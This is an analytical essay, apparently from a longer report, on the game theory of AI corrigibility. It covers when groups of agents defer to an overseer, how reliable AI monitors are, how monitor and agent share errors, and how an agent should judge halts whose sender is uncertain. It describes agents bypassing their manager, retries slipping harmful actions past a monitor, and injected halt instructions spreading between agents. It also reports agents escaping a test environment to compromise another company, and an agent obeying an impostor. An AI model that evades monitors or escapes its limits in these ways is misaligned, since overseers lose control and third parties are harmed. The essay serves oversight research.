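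This differs from the earlier cases for refusing a halt. In the File Deletion Game, an agent that bypassed its overseer expected the result to be better for her. Here, both agents expect the firm to do worse than if they had both asked, even though they disagree about both campaigns. Agent 1 expects −0.10 from the outcome they reach and 0.39 if they had both asked, while agent 2 expects 0.10 and 0.40.

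Sharing a budget is what makes the agents so much less willing to wait. By a new calculation, an agent with a share w of the budget, which rates its own campaign at μ and the other at −μ, waits for the manager while the other agent acts only if

μ ≤ w × σ² / (2β)

This is w times the limit for an agent working alone, or 0.2 for agent 1 and 0.3 for agent 2, compared with 0.5 for either alone. With a smaller share, less depends on the manager's decision, and she is most likely to err when little depends on it.

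Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether these failures get worse in larger groups, but in this example they do. Suppose n campaigns share the budget equally, any campaign that doesn't run leaves its share to the rest, and each agent rates its own at μ and every other at −μ. By the same method, when all the others act, an agent waits only if μ is at most σ²/(4β(n − 1)). With σ and β still equal to 1, that limit is 0.25 for two agents and about 0.03 for ten. In the group of ten, even a slight preference for its own campaign would lead an agent to skip the manager.

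### How much depends on the agents disagreeing

Agent 1 thinks campaign 1 has a 68% chance of making money. Agent 2 puts the chance at 32%, and each knows the other's figure. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people who start with the same prior beliefs can't hold different probabilities for an event, as these agents do, if those probabilities are *common knowledge* (both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on).

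Therefore, either the advertising agents started with different priors or they aren't reasoning as the theorem assumes. Different priors are plausible for systems from two developers, or for agents that each learned to promote one campaign, but less so for two copies of the same model that have only read different files.

The table shows what happens if the agents agree instead, with everything else unchanged. The second and third rows are new calculations.

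| Expected value of each campaign | Only pure equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Each agent rates its own at 0.48 and the other at −0.48 | Both act |
| Both rate campaign 1 at 0.48 and campaign 2 at −0.48 | Agent 1 waits, agent 2 switches off |
| Both rate both campaigns at 0 | Both wait |

In the second row, agent 2 scraps its campaign because it expects 0.49 from doing so and 0.39 from leaving the choice to an error-prone manager. The group still counts as incorrigible, but no agent has bypassed the manager. In this example, agents launch campaigns without permission only because they openly disagree. The shared-server example shows that disagreement isn't always necessary, since two agents with identical beliefs can both be led to act when their actions are worth more together.

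### Taking turns and making promises

The order of moves also matters. Suppose agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 sees the choice. If agent 1 acts, agent 2 will act too, and agent 1 expects −0.10. If agent 1 waits, agent 2 will also wait, because it expects 0.40 from waiting and 0.39 from acting. Agent 1 therefore expects 0.39 from waiting, so it waits and the group defers.

If agent 2 goes first, the failure returns. Agent 1 will act whether agent 2 waits or acts, so agent 2 expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting. (These results are also new, but they follow directly from the published table.)

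A designer could get the benefit of the first order without making the agents take turns by building agent 1 to always wait, whatever its estimates. Agent 2 would then choose to wait too. Building only agent 2 this way would not be enough, because agent 1 would still gain by acting, getting 0.41 instead of 0.39. One agent that always defers can therefore keep a whole group deferential, depending on which agent it is.

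Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication might help agents coordinate on waiting, but warn that agents could also use it to mislead one another. In the advertising example, both agents would like to agree to wait, but a promise alone wouldn't work because agent 1 would gain 0.02 by breaking it, and agent 2 knows this. Some outside mechanism would have to enforce agent 1's promise.

Sharing evidence could do more. If the agents disagree only because they have seen different sales figures, exchanging those figures should bring their beliefs together. Either of the last two rows of the table above could then apply, depending on what the figures show.

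The most practical remedy may be to change the jobs so that their values add. If the firm gave each campaign its own fixed budget and the campaigns didn't compete for customers, z would again be just the value of the agent's own campaign. Its mean would be 0.48, below the limit of 0.5, so both agents would wait.

### One bad equilibrium is enough to fail

Under the strict definition of group corrigibility, a group fails if some agent strictly prefers not to wait in any equilibrium, even if everyone waiting is also an equilibrium. With the 40/60 split, Agrawal and colleagues find a range of beliefs for which there is one equilibrium where both agents wait and another where both act. Agents with those beliefs might always wait in practice.

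Whether agents that share an overseer would defer to it depends on what each expects the others to do. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) analyses a game with the same structure, although it isn't about shutdown. Each of two agents can either make a query, which reduces its payoff by 0.10, or work locally. Each receives 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both work locally. If only one queries, it receives −0.10 and the other receives 0.50.

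It is an equilibrium for both agents to query and also for both to work locally, but they do better if both query. Given these payoffs, an agent gains by querying only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will too, so an agent with no idea what its partner will do should work locally. If making a query subtracts between 0.15 and 0.30 from an agent's payoff, the agents would still do better if both queried, but this is no longer an equilibrium. Similarly, the advertising agents would do better if both waited, but that is not an equilibrium.

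The strict definition therefore seems reasonable for a safety test. If agents defer only while each is nearly certain that the rest will, one unexpected launch could make all of them stop asking. But failing the test doesn't show that a group bypasses its overseer, which matters when reading claims that corrigibility breaks down in groups.

### Agents unsure which game they are playing

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) uses an even stricter definition, under which the only Nash equilibrium must be for both agents to ask the human. Each agent in the model can take action α, take action β or ask. The human directs those who ask to the best available outcome with probability p and to the worst otherwise. The agents aren't sure which of two games they are playing.

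In one example, two industrial robots don't know which of them should process resource α and which should process β. Both receive the same payoff:

| Robot 1 takes | Robot 2 takes | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | α | 3 | 3 |
| α | β | 4 | 1 |
| β | α | 1 | 4 |
| β | β | 2 | 2 |

Dable-Heath and colleagues solved games like this by computer and mapped the conditions under which both agents ask. For this game, the boundary can be calculated by hand. Suppose the two games are equally likely. If both robots ask, the expected payoff is 4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. If robot 1 takes α while robot 2 asks, the expected payoff is 2 + 1.5p. Asking is therefore better when p is above 2/3. The same is true if the other robot acts directly, so above 2/3 the only equilibrium is for both to ask. If the robots are instead 90% sure they are in game 1, the human has to be right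 about 95% of the time for asking to be better.

So far, this resembles the single-agent game. The results differed more when Dable-Heath and colleagues made the agents unsure whether their interests conflict. One of the games they might be playing was *harmonic*, like rock-paper-scissors, which has no pure equilibrium because, whatever the agents choose, at least one would do better by switching. For some beliefs about which game they were in, an agent asked the human more often as the human became less reliable. This is probably because, when agents randomise in equilibrium, each one's probabilities have to keep the other indifferent between its options, so they don't depend only on how useful the human is.

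The payoffs in this part of the model are questionable. As the formulas are written, a human overseer who decides well gives each agent its own best payoff. If both agents ask in the harmonic game, both receive 4. But the game's four outcomes give the agents 2 and 3, 3 and 2, 4 and 1, or 1 and 4. No instruction could give both agents 4, so a real overseer would have to favour one of them or accept less than 4 for both. The odd result might disappear in a model in which the overseer had to choose among these outcomes. The problem doesn't affect the finding for the robots, because they share a payoff.

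### A defender, an attacker and a human adviser

Sometimes only one of the agents should defer. Dable-Heath and colleagues consider a security agent that defends a network against an attacking agent. The defender can take either of two actions or ask a human, who sees the attacker's move before answering. The attacker knows which game they are playing but doesn't know about the human.

Suppose the defender's two actions are to cut a server off from the network or leave it connected. Asking is better than cutting it off if

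p × (expected gain where leaving it is better) > (1 − p) × (expected loss where cutting it off is better)

Each expectation averages over the defender's beliefs and the attacker's possible moves, counting cases where the other action is better as 0. Asking must also pass the corresponding test against leaving the server connected. Dable-Heath and colleagues prove that the defender has an incentive to ask if asking passes both tests.

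If the stakes are equal whichever action is right, the conditions reduce to comparing the defender's confidence with the human's accuracy. A defender that is 80% sure of its preferred action should ask only if the human is right more than 80% of the time. This helps explain why Dable-Heath and colleagues found an almost straight boundary between asking and acting when they averaged over every pair of symmetric two-action games.

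The results in the extreme cases match those of the single-agent game. The defender should ask a perfectly reliable human whenever it has any doubt about which action is better, and it never gains by asking a human who chooses at random (p = 1/2) or always chooses wrongly (p = 0).

The assumption about the attacker is generous. A real attacker would probably guess that a security team was watching, and could set off hundreds of false alarms to tire the team and lower p. The defender would then have good reason to stop asking during the attack, when its mistakes could do the most damage. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect agents to defer less in larger systems, because with more attackers and more possible actions they learn less from the human's answers. They also note that a defender that asks about everything is no longer autonomous.

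### What the others learn when one agent is interrupted

The agents in these games begin with fixed beliefs. Agents that learn from experience can also learn from interruptions, including interruptions of other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road.

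Adam's self-driving car is in front of Bob's, which can't pass it. Both cars learn by trial and error, with a reward for arriving quickly and a small penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is right behind him because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns that it arrives sooner if it follows too closely. Adam's brake still works, but when it snows and he needs to slow down, he is afraid to use it. Bob's car has learned to keep Adam from interrupting his own car, even though nobody has ever interrupted Bob's.

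Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had earlier defined *safe interruptibility* for a single learner as learning to behave as well as it would have if nobody had ever interrupted it. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that giving each car a learning method with this property wouldn't solve the problem, because each car's results also depend on what the other is doing. They therefore propose a condition for groups that requires agents to keep trying every action in every situation despite the interruptions. It also requires that what agents learn from an action in a given situation not depend on how likely interruptions are.

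Whether a group meets this condition depends on what its members can see. *Joint action learners* observe everyone's actions and keep a separate estimate for each combination. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that interruptions don't distort these estimates if the learning rule ignores the interruptions. Such a rule isn't enough for *independent learners*, which record only their own actions.

The proof uses two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose, with invented percentages, that agent B prefers 1 but picks at random 20% of the time, so it plays 0 in 10% of rounds. Agent A earns 1 if it also plays 0 in those rounds. If an operator forces B to play 1 in half of all rounds, B plays 0 in only 5% of rounds. Playing 0 then earns A a reward half as often, and A learns to value 0 less than it would have without the interruptions. A joint action learner would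 avoid this error because it would still record that the agents earn 1 when both play 0.

El Mhamdi and colleagues fix the problem by telling every agent when any of them has been interrupted, so that all of them can discard what happened in that step. Bob's car would then learn nothing from the moments when Adam brakes. They prove that this restores the condition for independent learners, as long as interruptions depend on the situation and not on how an action turned out. If an operator interrupted only after bad outcomes, and those steps were discarded, the agents would learn as if bad outcomes never happened.

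The guarantee protects the agents' estimates, but interruptions can still steer a group towards one equilibrium over another by making some situations more common. The proofs are also limited to agents that store their estimates in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work and warn that a network might overfit to the situations that interruptions push it into.

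## How much a halt from another AI system should count

An engineer with a dozen agents to watch can't read every job before it runs. The company could give some of that work to a *monitor*, a second AI system that reviews each deletion the storage agent proposes and can halt it. Assume that the company has authorised the monitor to do this, so that only its reliability is in doubt. (Halts from impostors are a separate problem.)

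A non-exhaustive search of the literature found no formal model of one AI system halting another. Dable-Heath and colleagues study agents that ask a human, rather than each other, for direction. One test of *The Oversight Game* used a language model as the overseer, but its theorems are about a human who has nobody else to consult. The reliability rule here is therefore a new calculation. It applies the earlier result for an error-prone human overseer to a monitor, using invented values for the files.

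### What carries over from a human overseer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected their result to apply beyond humans. They conclude that a cooperative agent has a reason to defer to "another actor" if the agent is unsure what that actor wants and the actor is good at choosing what it wants. In their game, what the actor wants is also good for the principal, but a monitor's aims can differ from what is good for the principal. The storage agent is unsure what the company wants, so a monitor that skilfully pursued some other aim would give it no reason to wait.

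The formula for Δ still holds, because it depends only on how often actions of each value go ahead, not on who stops them. But waiting can now be the worse choice. A rational human overseer knows whether U is positive because U is the value to her, whereas the monitor has to estimate U from what it can observe, so it can make mistakes even if it reasons perfectly.

In a pipeline with a monitor, the agent or the monitor can usually ask a person, whereas the agent in the original game has nobody else to consult.

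### How reliable the monitor has to be

With the storage agent's usual numbers (a 0.8 chance of +10 and a 0.2 chance of −20), deleting the backups without review is worth 4. The earlier formula for an overseer who makes two kinds of mistake also gives the value of accepting the monitor's halts. If the monitor halts harmful deletions at rate t and harmless ones at rate f, that value is

0.8 × 10 × (1 − f) − 0.2 × 20 × (1 − t) = 4 + 4t − 8f

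Accepting is better than acting at once only if 4t is greater than 8f, which means that t must be more than twice f.

The monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, easily passes this test. The monitor is a language model that reviews shell commands and other risky actions before they run in the agent's "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls. With t = 0.83 and f = 0.004, accepting the monitor's halts is worth about 7.3. After a halt, there is a 98% chance that someone needs the files.

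A high catch rate isn't enough to justify accepting a monitor's halts. Suppose a different monitor catches 90% of harmful deletions but also halts half of the harmless ones. Accepting its halts is worth 3.6, less than the 4 from acting at once. Only 31% of its halts protect files that someone needs, so after a halt the agent should still expect the deletion to be worth about +0.7.

The last column of the table shows how likely the agent must think harm is before accepting a halt is better than either acting immediately or leaving the files alone.

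| Monitor | t | f | Value of accepting its halts | Smallest chance of harm at which accepting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's monitor | 0.83 | 0.004 | 7.3 | 0.24% |
| Its first stage alone | 0.934 | 0.085 | 7.1 | 4.4% |
| Alarm-prone monitor (invented) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 3.6 | 22% |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 | Never |

The first stage of Claude Code's monitor is a quick yes-or-no filter, which Anthropic tells to err towards blocking. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags, which removes most of the false halts but lets more harmful actions through. The storage agent does better with both stages, but the filter alone would be better if losing needed files were worth −32 or worse.

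An agent that is 99% sure the backups are junk should accept a halt only if t is at least about 50 times f, so it should accept halts from the full monitor but not from the filter alone.

These rates may not hold for the storage agent. Fifty-two actions are a small sample. The 0.4% false-halt rate comes mostly from routine tool calls, so the rate for deletions, f, is probably higher. An agent that is 80% sure still does better to accept the halt as long as f is below 41%, but for an agent that is 99% sure, the limit is 1.7%.

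The rule also assumes that a false halt loses the whole benefit of the deletion. In Claude Code, the agent receives a reason when it is halted and usually finds another way to do the job. If a false halt took away only 1 of the 10 points, the condition would be 4t > 0.8f, and even the alarm-prone monitor would meet it.

But retries also give harmful actions more chances to get past the monitor. If the monitor's misses were independent, an agent that tried a harmful deletion in three different forms would get at least one through 43% of the time. Claude Code stops and hands over to a person after three halts in a row or 20 in a session.

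### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

In the rule, t is the share of this particular agent's mistakes that the monitor catches. Suppose a monitor halts 80% of harmful deletions in general and 20% of harmless ones. It passes, since 0.8 is four times 0.2. But if both systems treat files in a folder called "old" as unneeded, the monitor will approve the agent's mistaken deletions from that folder. If these make up half of the agent's mistakes and the monitor catches 80% of the rest, t falls to 0.4. The monitor still halts 20% of harmless deletions, so accepting its halts now gains nothing.

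Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A more capable monitor may therefore be less independent of the system it monitors.

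Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grading model accepted wrong answers that matched its own and rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. For a monitor, the first error lowers t and the second raises f. The 60% figure can't be used directly in the rule because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. The rule depends on how often the monitor misses the storage agent's mistakes.

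Adding monitors doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but halting whenever any monitor objects can block many harmless actions. If each of 15 monitors wrongly halted 5% of harmless deletions, independently of the rest, at least one would object to 54% of them. Since t can't be more than twice that, the group would fail the test even if it caught every harmful deletion.

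Some monitors are more similar to the agent than others. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models check answers to questions from nine benchmarks. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own work. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking. Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered. A monitor's check may therefore help less in deciding whether the legal department needs a set of backups, since that is a factual question.

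AI models with different brand names can still make the same kinds of mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how alike 38 models were by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts in pairs, since texts with common patterns compress better together. They corrected for how often each character occurred, then looked at the models' mistakes on ten other benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most alike pairs to 0.086 for the least alike, which is still above chance. How much the answers differed in meaning made almost no difference to shared failure. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing an unlike pair produces a better monitor.

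*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models acting as monitors miss risky actions more often when the action appears in their own earlier turn than when a user presents the same action in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had produced the action didn't have this effect by itself. A company that uses one model as both agent and monitor should therefore at least start a fresh conversation for each review. Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests on fixed examples can overstate how reliably monitors judge their own actions.

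### Giving the monitor separate evidence

A monitor can also help by seeing things the agent can't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves that if the overseer's observations add nothing to the agent's, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the agent never waits for the overseer. A monitor that reads only the storage agent's own log has no extra information. It can still catch the agent's errors in reasoning from the log, but only if it doesn't make the same errors. A monitor that can see the legal department's list of protected files, which the agent can't see, can catch the agent's mistakes even if both run on the same model.

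*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a monitor's evidence can matter. A user asks a coding agent to clear out old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes a standard command. In one workspace, the command deletes only build files. In another, it deletes the source code and its history, because a file the command relies on has different contents. A monitor that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart, so its t and f are equal and, like the coin, it fails the test.

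An alternative, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace before deciding whether to allow it. A language model receives a short report of what the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it attempted. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the workspace and gives the agent a reason.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks with harm hidden in a tool, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. Giving the monitor only a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm but not false blocks, while letting it observe the real effects reduced both.

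The tasks favour Caper because their harm is hidden where a text-reading monitor can't see it. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the gap was smaller, with harm in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and at least 14.8% with the alternatives. Restoring the workspace also can't undo anything that has left it, so Caper has to block outside connections during the trial run. This limit would matter for the storage agent.

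Anthropic found that hiding information from a monitor can also help. Claude Code's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic withholds the explanations because they could persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and the tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. Including both made the monitor worse at catching actions that went too far. Because this monitor has less information than the agent, a perfectly rational agent would gain nothing from it. It is useful because the agent makes mistakes, and the monitor is less likely to repeat those mistakes if it doesn't receive the agent's arguments.

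### When the monitor should halt and when it should ask

The monitor has its own estimate, q, of the probability that someone needs the files. If it can only allow or halt the deletion, allowing is worth 10 − 30q and halting is worth 0, so it should halt when q is above 1/3.

Suppose it can also refer the decision to a person who chooses correctly 90% of the time, and that interrupting her loses 1. Referring is then worth

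0.9 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.1 × 20 × q − 1 = 8 − 11q

The monitor should allow the deletion when q is below about 11%, halt it when q is above about 73%, and refer it to her in between. These thresholds apply if the deletion stays on hold until she answers. Delaying the deletion of old backups does little harm, but if stopping a job halfway could corrupt a database, the monitor would need to ask before the job started.

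The case for referring the decision to a person depends heavily on how carefully that person reviews it. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

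Suppose an inattentive person catches 13.6% of harmful deletions and wrongly halts 3% of harmless ones. The 3% is based on Claude Code's users, who reject about 3% of permission prompts. At q = 1/3, where allowing and halting have equal expected value, asking the inattentive person is worth 0.7 and asking the careful person is worth 5.3, before subtracting the loss from the interruption. If an interruption reduces the value by 1, the monitor should never refer a deletion to the inattentive person.

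The same study suggests that people and the monitor tend to miss the same things. The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor let through, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it caught. (These percentages are new calculations from Anthropic's counts.) Routinely sending a tired person everything that the monitor approves would therefore catch very few additional dangerous commands.

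Anthropic sells the monitor it was testing. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so engineers guarding their own files might do better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. A monitor should probably refer few decisions to the user, and present them as choices about what the user wants.

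Those are also the decisions for which the monitor most needs a person. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up some proposed code changes doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite their history. The monitor can learn what a command does by running it in a sealed copy of the workspace, but it needs someone at the company to say whether the company would accept the result.

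The storage agent can also refer decisions, so it doesn't have to ignore a monitor that fails the test. Suppose it accepts every halt from the alarm-prone monitor but appeals each one to the careful person. Her decisions on the halted deletions add 3.24 to the original 3.6, and interrupting her for 58% of deletions subtracts 0.58. The total is about 6.3, compared with 4 for deleting without review and 5.8 for asking her about every deletion. The monitor's halts are too unreliable to be final, but they are useful for choosing which deletions she should see, as long as she doesn't make the same mistakes as the monitor.

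## What to do when the halting party's authority is uncertain

The company had authorised its monitor to halt the storage agent, and the agent knew this. Suppose instead that the agent receives a message in the middle of a deletion, signed with the engineer's name, telling it to stop. The message may have come from the engineer, from someone who guessed her password, or from another AI agent that found the instruction on a web page and passed it on. The storage agent now has to judge whether the sender has the authority to stop it, as well as whether the deletion is good for the company.

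### Authority and being right

| | Right about U | Mistaken about U |
|---|---|---|
| **Has authority** | The engineer halts the deletion of files that the legal department needs | The head of IT halts a harmless deletion that she has mistaken for another job |
| **Has no authority** | An intruder who has read the legal department's email halts the deletion of files it needs | A prankster halts a harmless deletion |

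The agent sees only the halt, so it can't look up which of these cases it is in.

Under all three positions, the agent stops for the engineer, but the positions differ on whether it should stop for the head of IT. On the information view, it stops for her if halts like hers usually protect needed files, even though this one doesn't. On the second view, it continues if it knows something about the job that she has missed. On the third, it stops, and the company loses the 10 that the deletion was worth.

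All of these views have trouble with the intruder. Under the first two, a halt matters only for what it reveals about U, so the system would treat a well-informed intruder like a well-informed employee. Authority should matter under the third view, but most designs based on it would stop even for the prankster. A design that obeyed only the company's own people would refuse the intruder's halt and delete the files, losing 20.

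Obeying the intruder avoids that loss but lets a stranger decide when the company's agents work. The agent can avoid both problems by treating his message as information rather than an instruction. It has no duty to stop just because he tells it to, but if anyone claims that the legal department needs the files, the agent has a good reason to check before deleting them.

### How sure the agent has to be

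The off-switch game provides a way to calculate how much doubt about the sender of a halt command an agent should tolerate. The thresholds here are new calculations that reuse the storage agent's invented numbers. Deleting the backups without review has a 0.8 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.2 chance of being worth −20, so its expected value is still 4.

Let q be the probability, before any halt arrives, that a genuine overseer controls the channel that halts come through. She is perfectly rational, so obeying her is worth 8. Otherwise an impostor controls the channel and halts a share h of all deletions at random, so obeying him is worth 4 × (1 − h). An agent that accepts every halt therefore expects

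8q + 4 × (1 − q) × (1 − h)

This is more than 4 when q exceeds h/(1 + h). If the impostor would halt one deletion in ten, the agent should accept halts when it thinks the chance that the genuine overseer is in control is above 9%. The threshold rises to one third if the impostor would halt half of all deletions, and to one half if he would halt every one.

A hostile party would do more damage by halting every harmless deletion and letting the harmful ones through. Obeying this party is worth −4, so accepting halts is worth 8q − 4 × (1 − q), and the agent should accept them only if q exceeds 2/3.

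These thresholds apply to the channel as a whole. Once a particular halt has arrived, the agent should stop if there is more than a one in six chance that the halt is genuine, whatever the value of h, because wrongly continuing loses 20 and wrongly stopping loses only 4 on average. With the hostile party, wrongly stopping loses 10, so the chance must be more than one in three.

An agent's confidence in its own plan also affects whom it believes. Suppose it is 90% sure that the channel is genuine and thinks an impostor would halt half of all deletions. If it is 80% sure that the backups are junk, it should put the chance that a halt came from the overseer at 78%. If it is 99% sure that they are junk, that chance falls to 15%, because it expects that a genuine overseer would almost never have a reason to halt. The confident agent therefore dismisses the halt as a fake, and would need to be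 96% sure of the channel to accept it. This worsens the weakness of the information view, since an agent that is certain and wrong now has a second reason to ignore the person trying to stop it.

An agent that puts obedience above everything else has the opposite problem, because anyone who can produce a faintly plausible halt can stop it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to stop systems already in operation, reports a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility scale can't express the rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never permissible. The penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. An agent with such a penalty for ignoring a genuine halt would have to stop even if the chance that the halt was genuine were one in a million.

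### Pausing to check

The agent can also stop for now, find out who sent the halt, and then decide. Suppose q and h are both 0.5. A halt then arrives for 35% of deletions, and two in seven of those halts are genuine. After a halt, the agent's options are worth:

- Carry on regardless: 2/7 × (−20) + 5/7 × 4 = −2.86
- Stop for good: 0
- Pause, learn who sent the halt, and carry on only if it was the impostor: 5/7 × 4 = 2.86

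The last figure is the most that checking the sender's identity can add. Any delay or mistake reduces that benefit, and a check that is wrong one time in three adds nothing.

The storage agent could check by calling the engineer on a number the company already has on file. When she answers, she can also say whether the deletion should go ahead. If she makes that decision whenever a halt turns out to be false, pausing is worth 5/7 × 8 = 5.71, twice as much as learning only who sent it. If nobody answers, the agent has learned nothing and should stay stopped, because carrying on is still worth −2.86.

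Someone other than the agent should judge the result of the check, because an agent with a faulty goal could decide that a halt was fake as easily as it could decide that the overseer was mistaken. Perez warns that a capable system can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it. He also separates the model, which only produces output, from the program that acts on that output. A company can stop the program by revoking a password or closing an account, whatever the model produces. If the program also checks who sent each halt, the check doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of the sender.

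### Four rules compared

The next table uses a few more invented numbers to compare four rules the company could give its agent, plus an agent that ignores all halts. As soon as a halt arrives, the agent can test a credential, such as a signed code. The test accepts the genuine overseer 90% of the time and an impostor 10% of the time. The agent can also pause for a fully reliable check, which loses 0.5, and carry on if the halt was false. In the last column, the agent is 99% sure that the backups are junk when its evidence warrants only 80%. Random impostors halt half of all deletions.

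| Rule | Random impostor, q = 0.5 | Hostile party, q = 0.5 | Overconfident agent, random impostor, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every halt | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Obey any halt | 5.0 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Obey only recognised principals | 5.7 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Weigh the halt as evidence | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Pause, then verify | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.5 |

**Obeying any halt** works well when impostors are rare, and it protects the company from an overconfident agent. Against a hostile party, it is worse than having no off switch. Perez describes a real agent that shut itself down for a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. It also deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Stopping might have lost the owner an afternoon's work, but the other two actions were much more serious, and neither was a halt. A company that wants its agent to stop for anyone should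 limit the rule to stopping.

**Obeying only recognised principals** is the natural response to that case, and it does better against attackers. But people outside the company can also have good reason to stop the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. It had every right to protect its own systems, even though it had no standing to act for OpenAI. An agent that listened only to its principals would have ignored any request from Hugging Face to stop. An agent that receives such a request should at least pause and tell its principals.

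**Weighing the halt as evidence** does badly in the table because the agent using this rule doesn't check the credential. If it did, it would match the previous rule in all three columns. But if its confidence in the last column then rose from 99% to 99.9%, it would again ignore halts, even those with a valid credential.

**Pausing to verify** does best in every column, though not by much. If each pause lost 1 instead of 0.5, recognising credentials would do slightly better in the first column. The company could also combine the two rules, so that the agent stops for recognised halts and pauses to check the rest. In the first column, this also earns about 5.8, with a third fewer checks. Pausing has this advantage only if the agent has someone to ask and the job can wait.

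### False halts used to block work

A competitor or disgruntled employee might send false halts to keep the company's agents from working. If the agent obeys any halt, the company loses an average of 4 for each random false one. Pausing to verify reduces the average loss to 0.5, but an attacker could send hundreds of false halts with almost no effort and tire the engineer who has to check them.

When a channel has carried too many false halts, it is safer for the agent to ignore only the sender who failed the check than to ignore the whole channel. Ignoring the channel would also block the engineer's own halts on it, which would help the attacker more than a delay would. The engineer should also have a separate channel that outsiders can't write to, and halts on that channel should always take effect at once.

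An AI agent can send a false halt even when no one in the company means harm. For example, an agent that reads incoming email might find a hidden instruction to tell every other agent to stop. If each agent obeyed and passed the message on, one email could halt them all. Checking with a person once and sharing the answer among the agents would prevent this and take little of that person's time.

### Jobs that are dangerous to abandon

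The calculations so far assume that stopping is worth 0, but leaving some jobs half done does more harm than not starting them. Suppose the storage agent is moving the files to a new server. The finished job has the same possible values as before, but stopping midway leaves no complete copy anywhere, a loss of 8. When q and h are both 0.5, finishing the job after a halt is worth −2.86, so the agent would do better to finish than to stop immediately. If it had received the halt before starting, it should not have started the job.

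Chemical plants have the same problem. Perez explains that an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed sequence. Similarly, the storage agent could finish the batch it is copying, check that one complete set of files exists, and then wait for the engineer. Perez notes that it is sometimes safest for the machine to stop itself before calling a person.

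An agent that can decide for itself where it is safe to stop could avoid a halt by deciding that the only safe place is the end of the job. The designers should therefore set the stopping points before the job starts, along with a limit on how long the agent may take to reach the next one. If a job has no safe stopping point, the agent should get permission for the whole job in advance, and the company should check who gives that permission more carefully than it would check who orders a halt.

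### Who may press which button

Long before AI, societies had to decide who may stop a dangerous machine. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that a kill switch is only the physical part of the answer, and that a legal system also has to settle who may use it, what evidence justifies using it, and whose knowledge counts. He compares four kinds of system.

| System | Who may stop it | What makes stopping difficult |
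|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Anyone nearby | People may not press the button, or may press it without cause |
| Process plant | Trained operators | The steps must come in the right order |
| Railway | People who can coordinate across the network | Stopping one train affects the others |
| Agentic AI | Often unclear | Control is split among many companies, and the system may work against the stop |

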